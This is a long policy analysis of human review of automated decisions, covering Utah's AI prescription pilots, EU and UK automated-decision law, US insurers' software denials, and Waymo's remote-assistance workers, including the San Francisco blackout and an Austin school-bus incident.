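The state also received the results of a red-team exercise, in which outside testers try to make a system misbehave. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page with a status report from about three months into the pilot, describes the findings only in general terms. The testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances.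 Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by the time of the status report.

A less typical user, who wants a drug he shouldn't have or fears losing one he depends on, has a reason to give the answers that lead to approval. In phase one a doctor might notice that his answers are inconsistent, but in phase two he would have the pills before a doctor reviewed the case. The red-team findings therefore matter more for phase two than for phase one, when the state received them.

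Access to the patient's medical record would help when patients lie or forget. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, examined whether to make this access a condition of the pilot. It weighed the advantages against the fact that clinicians often have little information when they renew prescriptions. The state's slides for the board later listed better requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

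### New pilots in October 2026

Utah has extended the staged approach to other companies, starting with Legion Health, whose AI renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. August AI runs the refill pilot and Expect Fitness runs the therapy pilot. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually work without human review. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

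Nolla Health's acne pilot goes furthest because the AI diagnoses the condition and chooses the treatment. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

Nolla's stages, described in the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, are stricter than Doctronic's and answer several of the criticisms above. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes out. To move on, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with doctors over hundreds of cases and no missed hard stops. Reviews then take place weekly, and later monthly on at least 10% of cases. After a severe injury or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go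 back to reviewing everything.

Even with a 95% standard, the outcome would depend on how the state measures agreement. Doctronic's results would fail if the state counted only agreement with the first doctor (91%) and pass if it counted agreement with either doctor (97%).

Nolla will also have more time than Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months on the day its product reaches customers, whereas Doctronic's began at signing, more than two months before launch.

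Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators alongside its new pilots. Evaluators approved by the Office will vet new proposals, and auditing firms and academic health organisations will check companies' decision logs and test their safeguards. An independent evaluation of Doctronic has also begun, which includes validating the data the company reports.

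Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. The *Frequently Asked Questions* treats any continuation as a new decision for the Office and doesn't state the pilot's current phase.

### What evidence should come before less review

The American College of Physicians (ACP) has urged the medical board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. The hard part is deciding what kind of evidence to require and how much is enough.

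If doctors check 250 renewals in a group of drugs and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for vitamin D, but it probably isn't for a drug that prevents strokes. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error. The Office's stated policy is to require more evidence where a wrong answer does more harm, yet it requires Doctronic to have 250 reviewed prescriptions in every group, whatever the risk.

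Better measurement would make each case more informative. Doctors who don't work for the company could decide some requests before seeing the AI's answer, which would show whether their agreement with it is independent. For some requests, they could also check the patient's full record for information the AI missed. The state should decide in advance how to count a case on which two doctors disagree.

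Agreement between doctors and an AI is only an indirect measure of how patients fare. The state has little evidence so far on benefits because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, after safety is better established. That order is cautious, but officials will have to decide whether to reduce review before they know how much patients benefit. Pavelle argues for the pilot on the grounds that people die because they don't take their medicines, partly because of delays in renewing prescriptions. If he is right, requiring doctors to review every renewal first also harms some patients' health, and the pilot could measure that harm.

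A randomised trial would be the most direct way to compare review before release with review afterwards. The state's slides include a clinical trial framework, with evidence from structured, monitored trials, as one of the long-term models. When a group of drugs reached phase two, the state could randomly assign half the patients taking them to approval before release and half to review the next day. It could then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. Serious harm would be too rare to show up in a trial of 1,000 patients, but gaps in treatment might be common enough to detect.

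Strict requirements take up doctors' time and slow the move to less review. At 3,000 checked cases for each of nine groups, Doctronic's doctors would have to review 27,000 renewals before the last group moved on, and the pilot spent at least seven months in a phase designed for 250 patients. For rarely used drugs, the requirement could keep doctors reviewing every renewal indefinitely. That might have been right for flecainide, had it stayed on the list, but it would waste doctors' time for melatonin.

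## Laws that reserve refusals and other serious decisions for a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This trust boundary applies however accurate the system is, so it covers a lender whose model is wrong once in 10,000 cases as well as one whose model is wrong once in ten. In Utah, by contrast, good results can move a group of medicines to a stage where no doctor approves a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

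The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In those cases, a human reviews the decision only after it is made and if the person asks.

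### A credit score that was already the decision

An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having software assess each case and a person sign at the end. The leading ruling on this arrangement, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

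The CJEU disagreed. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Given that finding, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself the automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

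The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank usually couldn't because it doesn't have the information. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores for others to act on.

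This ruling does not make every score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, observes that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several might get a different ruling, and the court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong.

The same reasoning could apply to any system where a person formally makes the final decision, such as a benefits office where a caseworker signs every refusal the chatbot drafts. SCHUFA involved separate companies, but European data protection authorities had already covered decisions within a single organisation in their 2018 guidelines. Under those guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court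 of Appeal ruled similarly against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said employees had looked at the cases, but the court wasn't persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

The rate at which a person agrees with the machine is weak evidence by itself of how much they rely on it, and it becomes weaker as the machine gets more accurate. Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 refusals and 30 are wrong. A caseworker who reads every file and finds every mistake agrees with 97% of the drafts, while one who signs everything unread agrees with 100%. If only five drafts are wrong, the careful caseworker agrees with 99.5%, just half a percentage point less than the one who reads nothing.

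The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

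### What the EU's AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through design requirements. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, hiring and deciding who gets public benefits. *Article 14*, the Act's oversight rule, requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The company must also provide the system in a form that helps its users stay aware of automation bias.

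Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. But national or EU law can waive the second check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

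A benefits office could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by having trained staff who monitor its chatbot's decisions and can stop it, but still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because no person had a real part in an individual refusal. The office has to meet both requirements because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place.

The AI Act's clause on automation bias has weaknesses. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the clause puts the responsibility mainly on the provider and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions whether authorities could easily enforce a duty about awareness of the bias. An inspector can check that the manual warns about over-reliance, but it is much harder to establish that a caseworker under time pressure remained aware of that risk.

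None of this applies yet, because an EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (EUR-Lex).

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

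Other systems already in use on the relevant start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installs a scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could remain exempt from Article 14 indefinitely, but it would still be subject to Article 22.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or health.

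Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive than the old ones. The regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the result and reach a human. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a British benefits office would find it harder to automate the son's disability ruling than a decision about council tax.

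The test still matters because an organisation with meaningful human involvement doesn't owe these safeguards. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what it expects in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system and its limits, and consider the data behind the decision. She should do this for every decision. Spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement, because they miss some people's cases, and neither does having designed the software.

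By these criteria, a caseworker who sees only a draft and an approve button isn't meaningfully involved. The ICO contrasts this kind of arrangement with one in which a personnel manager gets an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning. A separate draft ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

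For most organisations, the British test applies to favourable and unfavourable decisions alike. The ICO counts both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effect. In policing, the Act covers only adverse effects, so a fully automated decision to keep someone's seized phone would probably need safeguards, while a decision to return it would not. The police may also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

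The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A process that runs by default would not count as entirely automated if an officer could intervene, even if the officer never looked. Under the ICO's guidance, the same process in a bank would count as solely automated.

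### Software approves, clinicians refuse

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The usual rule is that software may approve a request, but a clinician must make or confirm a refusal on medical grounds.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the state can inspect it.

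Without the word "delaying", a system could comply with the law by leaving expensive requests in a queue for six weeks instead of refusing them. The law applies to fewer health plans than its wording suggests, though, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating the plans that many large employers fund themselves.

A rule like this also makes refusals more expensive. If a doctor's time costs an insurer $150 an hour and a proper review takes ten minutes, each review costs $25. Refusing a $60 blood test would save at most $35, before the cost of any appeal, so the insurer has a reason to let software approve doubtful cheap tests. For a $40,000 operation, the $25 is trivial, and the patient's protection depends on the doctor's judgement.

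Letting software approve but not refuse suits cases where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. But it means no person checks the approvals, and a wrong one can also harm the person who gets it. For example, a patient can suffer complications from a back operation she didn't need.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The $25 figure in that example depends on the doctor reading the file. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The software compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It could approve matching claims automatically, and the rest went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches.

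Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records the reporters obtained. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months. At $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs five cents, so its cost gives an insurer no reason to hesitate over a refusal.

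Cigna called the account biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures by checking whether doctors had submitted the right codes. It added that the checks didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, and that patients could appeal.

Part of this reply is sound. A simple comparison of codes may be very accurate, and a claim with the wrong code can be resubmitted. A refusal after treatment is also less dangerous than one that stops an operation, although it still leaves the patient with a bill. But the reply doesn't explain what the reviewing doctor contributed. Her signature adds nothing if matching the codes settles the question, and 1.2 seconds is too short for medical judgement if the question needs it.

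In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it had denied their insurance claims without the individual review it owed them (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Cigna replied that it couldn't confirm that its PxDx system had affected the first plaintiffs. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and let others proceed. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so the ruling didn't establish that the reviews were nominal.

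### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally required advance approval for few procedures. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for procedures such as spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators. Private companies do the reviews, and Medicare invited them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

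The payment scheme, by contrast, rewards denials. The companies get a percentage of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Suppose the share is 10%, the procedure costs $3,000 and the clinician's review costs $30. A denial that stands earns the company $300 before the cost of the review, while an approval earns nothing. If one in ten wrongly denied patients wins on appeal, the company still gains an average of $240 per wrong denial after paying for the review. It would break even only if nine in ten won.

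Medicare also reduces payments to companies that score poorly on quality measures, which should weaken the incentive. The clinician may have no financial stake herself, but her employer profits when she agrees with a machine's refusal, which makes it more important to check what she does.

Early problems involved delays more than refusals. On 6 February, Medicare told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The limit for a first decision was three days. Medicare told the Arizona contractor, Zyter, that it knew of no decision letters being sent. It asked the Washington contractor, Virtix Health, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems during a rushed start and said they hadn't affected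 its clinical reviews.

The clinician requirement did not help the people in those queues, because nobody had denied their requests. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where approval alone took four to eight weeks. Before the pilot, patients there typically had the procedure within about two weeks.

Cohen (2026) concludes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the programme's records show widespread delays and denials of care, along with reports of patient harm. She writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the records. Hanson is more cautious about the letters to the contractors, which don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary treatment. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients who called the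 trial "horrendous", while officials argued that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

WISeR has reduced the number of procedures it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, so a general decline in medical care doesn't explain the fall.

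The fall doesn't show whether patients are better off. Levin-Scherz notes that the services are all considered low-value, though some patients might benefit from them. The fall could come from correct refusals, wrong refusals, or doctors who stopped asking for approval. Delays could also explain part of it. If approval added four weeks to every procedure, about four weeks' worth of procedures from the first 26 weeks would move past the end of June, a drop of 15% even if every patient eventually got treatment. Figures for the second half of the year should help to separate a delay from a lasting reduction. They still won't show what the AI contributed, because the comparison states had no equivalent programme run by people alone.

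The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR effectively transfers the authority to decide certain claims to the companies. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents of the pilot may try to end it in the next spending bill.

### Why a person should decide even if the machine is more accurate

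Under the threshold formula, a caseworker should review refusals only if the review prevents enough errors to justify its cost. The laws above don't require that calculation. Their defenders usually argue that people should be able to get an explanation of a decision, contest it and hold someone responsible for it.

A person who loses something important is owed a reason that is about her in particular. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they did. "People like you often default" may be a good prediction, but it gives her nothing to correct. A loan officer can tell her that two missed payments in March caused the refusal, and she can answer that she was in hospital that month.

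That answer is useful only if somebody can act on it. Software can use only the facts its designers gave it a field for, and "in hospital in March" may not be one of them. A reviewer with enough discretion can ask for the discharge letter and change the outcome. A manager, a tribunal or the applicant can also ask her to justify her decision, and she can lose her job for carelessness. Nobody can hold a program to account, and an applicant may find it difficult to hold the company that runs it to account for one refusal among thousands.

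Requiring a person to decide can lead to more wrong refusals. Suppose the machine gets 1% of refusals wrong and caseworkers who decide alone get 4% wrong. Over 10,000 refusals, requiring a human decision would mean 400 wrong refusals instead of 100, and the 300 extra people may not feel that their dignity was respected. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that a general right of this kind is justified and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. People can also give inaccurate explanations of how they reached a decision.

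One compromise is to let the machine decide first and guarantee that a person will hear anyone who objects. The GDPR's contract and consent exceptions work this way, and so does most of the new British regime. This keeps the machine's accuracy for the majority, but the hearing helps only those who know they can object and have the energy to do so. If one in ten of the 100 wrongly refused people appeals and wins, 90 remain wrongly refused, probably including many of those who most needed help.

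The case for a human decision before any refusal is therefore strongest where the machine's data often lacks important facts and applicants are unlikely to appeal. Disability support meets both conditions, but a fixed penalty for filing a tax return late largely doesn't, because the filing date is on record and taxpayers can appeal if they have one of the few excuses that matter.

### Green's objection

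Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some stress that staff may overrule the software, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, and the research he reviewed suggests that people are poor at this.

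He also argues that the policies can harm the public they are meant to protect, by helping faulty systems into use. An agency that wants to buy a questionable risk-scoring tool can answer critics by promising that a trained official will make the final decision. The promise makes the purchase acceptable, although the official won't catch most of the tool's mistakes. When something goes wrong, the official is blamed instead of the people who chose the tool.

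Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

A reviewer who misses most of the machine's errors can still listen to an applicant and answer for the result, and a defender of human decisions can argue that these purposes matter more than accuracy. But both require the reviewer to do some work. A reviewer who signs in 1.2 seconds hears nobody and couldn't explain the decision.

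Green's proposal would keep human review but require evidence that it works before anyone relies on it. A supporter of Article 22 could accept that and still object that abolishing the requirement for review wouldn't improve the tools. An agency that no longer had to pay for reviewers might buy more tools, and applicants would lose the one person with the power to make an exception.

The SCHUFA ruling partly answers the charge that human review legitimises bad systems, because if the score effectively settles a decision, a person's signature doesn't take it outside Article 22. The organisation must then qualify for an exception and offer safeguards, but neither requirement directly tests whether the score is any good. Green's first stage addresses that question by requiring the agency to justify the tool itself, which a rule about reviewers can't do.

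### A standard that a regulator could test

The ICO's criteria describe real review well, but an organisation could claim to meet nearly all of them by pointing to a job description and a training course. Testing compliance would require measurements from the reviewers' work. The following table restates the legal criteria as things an inspector could check.

| What the reviewer needs | What to measure | Sign of nominal review |
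|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case, compared with the length of the file | Too little time to open the file |
| Information | Which documents she opened before deciding | Decisions based on the draft alone |
| Ability to find errors | Share of deliberately planted errors she catches | She catches few or none |
| Authority | What happens after she overrules the machine | Managers reverse her or mark her down |
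| Reasons | Whether letters cite facts from the case | Blank or interchangeable letters |

The time a reviewer spends on a file is the easiest measure to collect, but also the one most easily misread. Thirty seconds may be enough for a claim filed under the wrong name, and a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A minimum review time would catch the practice alleged at Cigna, but reviewers given that minimum as a target would mostly learn to wait before clicking.

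A test with planted errors is harder to fake. The office takes old cases with known answers, adds a wrong draft refusal to some, and mixes them into the reviewer's queue without telling her which they are. No claimant's money depends on the result. A small test is enough to expose review that catches nothing, because someone who catches half of all errors has only about a 3% chance of missing five planted ones in a row. To tell a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 80%, the office would need well over a hundred cases, so it should pool results across a team before drawing fine distinctions.

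The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones. If the chatbot tends to overlook a second household member, a test full of misspelled names will make reviewers seem better at catching its errors than they are. The organisation also benefits from an easy test, so an outside body should choose the cases, and some reviewers should decide a share of real cases before they see the machine's answer.

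Somebody must then set a pass mark. If 50 of every 1,000 draft refusals are wrong, a review team that catches 70% of them lets 15 through, and one that catches 40% lets 30 through. How many are acceptable is a judgment that whoever is politically accountable for the refusals should make. UK ministers already have a way to set the mark, because the 2025 Act lets them specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. In the EU, the GDPR already requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its data protection principles, so a regulator could reasonably ask a lender for its reviewers' results instead of their job descriptions.

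## Driverless cars that ask a remote worker

When the software in a driverless Waymo taxi is uncertain about something on the road, it can send a question to an office worker, who may be in Michigan or the Philippines. Waymo calls this remote assistance. Utah's prescription AI also escalates cases itself, but a patient can usually wait a day for a doctor, while a car in a traffic lane needs an answer in seconds.

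Suppose a lorry has broken down across a narrow street. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system matches it to an available worker certified for that type of question. The worker looks at the car's camera images and suggests a path around the lorry, which the car then checks against its own sensors. In one example Waymo filmed, the car waited for a cyclist to pass. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the process to phoning a friend, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the driving system can use or reject the worker's advice.

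Other requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. A senior team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

A passenger may be asleep, in a hurry or unable to drive, so the car can't rely on her to look out of the window and answer its question. Between trips, it has no passenger at all. The car keeps working on the question while it waits for a remote worker. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers, and that it sends some even when it could confidently proceed alone.

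### Seventy workers for three thousand cars

The letter gives the most detailed public figures on the service.

| | Waymo in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cars | More than 3,000, in six US cities |
| Paid rides per week | More than 400,000 |
| Driverless miles per week | More than 4 million |
| Remote workers on duty at any time | About 70 |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
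| Median one-way signal delay | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Average time from request to answer | "A matter of seconds" |
| Requests per mile or per trip | Withheld |

Waymo's fleet has grown since then. A federal inquiry in November 2026 covered 2,895 cars. That is nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026), so the whole fleet would be about 3,900.

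Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material because its cars resolve so many themselves, which is a fair objection. But Markey had also asked how often a worker's input changed the car's plan, a figure that avoids this problem, and Waymo withheld that too, as a trade secret.

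The staffing figures set only a loose limit on how often the cars ask for help. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour of work. If every request took 30 seconds and nobody paused, the workers could answer one request every three miles or so. If the cars actually made one request every 100 miles, each worker would be busy for less than two minutes an hour. The public therefore can't tell from these figures whether the cars need help constantly or hardly ever.

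Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At the February ratio of 43 cars per worker, a fleet that size would need about 470 workers on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves.

### The San Francisco blackout

A staffing level that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars wait for the answer. This makes the confirmation a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

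For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote workers rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the delays that remote assistance caused. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

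Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to release the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing, officials watched video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary Waymos, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

Requests from different cars normally have unrelated causes, such as a blocked lane in Phoenix and a street party in Los Angeles, so they arrive at different times and a small team can serve a large fleet. During the blackout, hundreds of cars sent the same question at once. Suppose 400 cars are in the dark area, each drives for two minutes between questions, and the workers can answer 60 of their questions a minute. If answers were instant, the cars would send 200 requests a minute. At 60 answers a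 minute, about 120 cars are moving at any moment and the other 280 are waiting, each for nearly five minutes. Doubling the number of answers per minute would cut the wait to about 80 seconds. If the cars instead asked at only a third as many traffic lights, the wait would fall to about 40 seconds with no extra workers.

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This moves the trust boundary during a blackout, because the cars cross more dark junctions without asking a remote worker.

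Waymo says it adopted the old confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment. An unnecessary question causes little disruption when there are few cars, but much more when hundreds of them are blocking junctions. But the safety of the new rule depends on how often workers used to stop a car from going at the wrong moment, which Waymo doesn't report in its filing.

Stopping to wait for an answer can be a safe default for one car but a poor one when a whole fleet does it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Workers may therefore need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A better default is for the vehicle to move out of the way. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to pull safely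 off the freeway if no worker responds. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but in the blackout the connection worked and the problem was the queue for remote workers.

A blackout alert also covers only one kind of event that can disrupt many cars at once. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, fireworks and traffic jams disrupted Waymo's cars in San Francisco and drained many of their batteries.

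### A wrong answer about a school bus

Three weeks after the blackout, a remote worker gave a car in Austin the wrong answer. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same,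 and there was no collision.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. When the investigation opened, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

The car had correctly stopped, and the worker's answer caused it to start moving again. Five human drivers, who could see the street for themselves, also passed the bus. A single case can't establish how often workers make such mistakes, and the threshold rule depends on that error rate.

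Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or received outdated pictures, but neither explanation fits well. The workers with foreign licences are in the Philippines, and this worker was in Michigan. The bus already had its stop arms out when the Waymo stopped, and four cars had passed it by the time the worker replied. A picture taken before the arms came out would have been many seconds old, while the median delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds.

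The wording of the question may have mattered more. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a worker might answer "No" because the vehicle looks like another kind of bus, the lights seem to be off, or the picture is too poor to tell. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what the worker could see, how long the answer took, or whether the screen had a "can't tell" option.

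The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. The worker supplied a fact, and the software used it to drive on. If the question had been "Is it safe and legal to pass?", the worker might have looked for children at the roadside as well as for lights. Workers can answer narrow questions quickly, and supervisors can easily check the answers afterwards. But such questions leave little room for a worker to point out something the software's designers didn't think to ask about.

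### Why the car could not catch the mistake

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when a worker suggests a path, because the car can check whether anything is in the way. When a car asks whether a bus has its signals on, it does so because it can't tell, so it may have no good way to recognise a wrong answer. The Austin car broke the law that protects children before they step into the road, although its sensors could still have kept it from hitting a child who stepped out.

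Waymo could make the system safer by accepting a yes from one worker but requiring a second worker to confirm a no. A wrong yes makes the car wait a little longer behind a bus, while a wrong no may lead it to drive past children. If workers looking at active signals wrongly answered no once in 200 times, two workers who erred independently would both be wrong once in 40,000 times. The real gain would be smaller, because both workers would see the same pictures and a poor one could mislead them both. The second check would also lengthen the queue in a busy hour.

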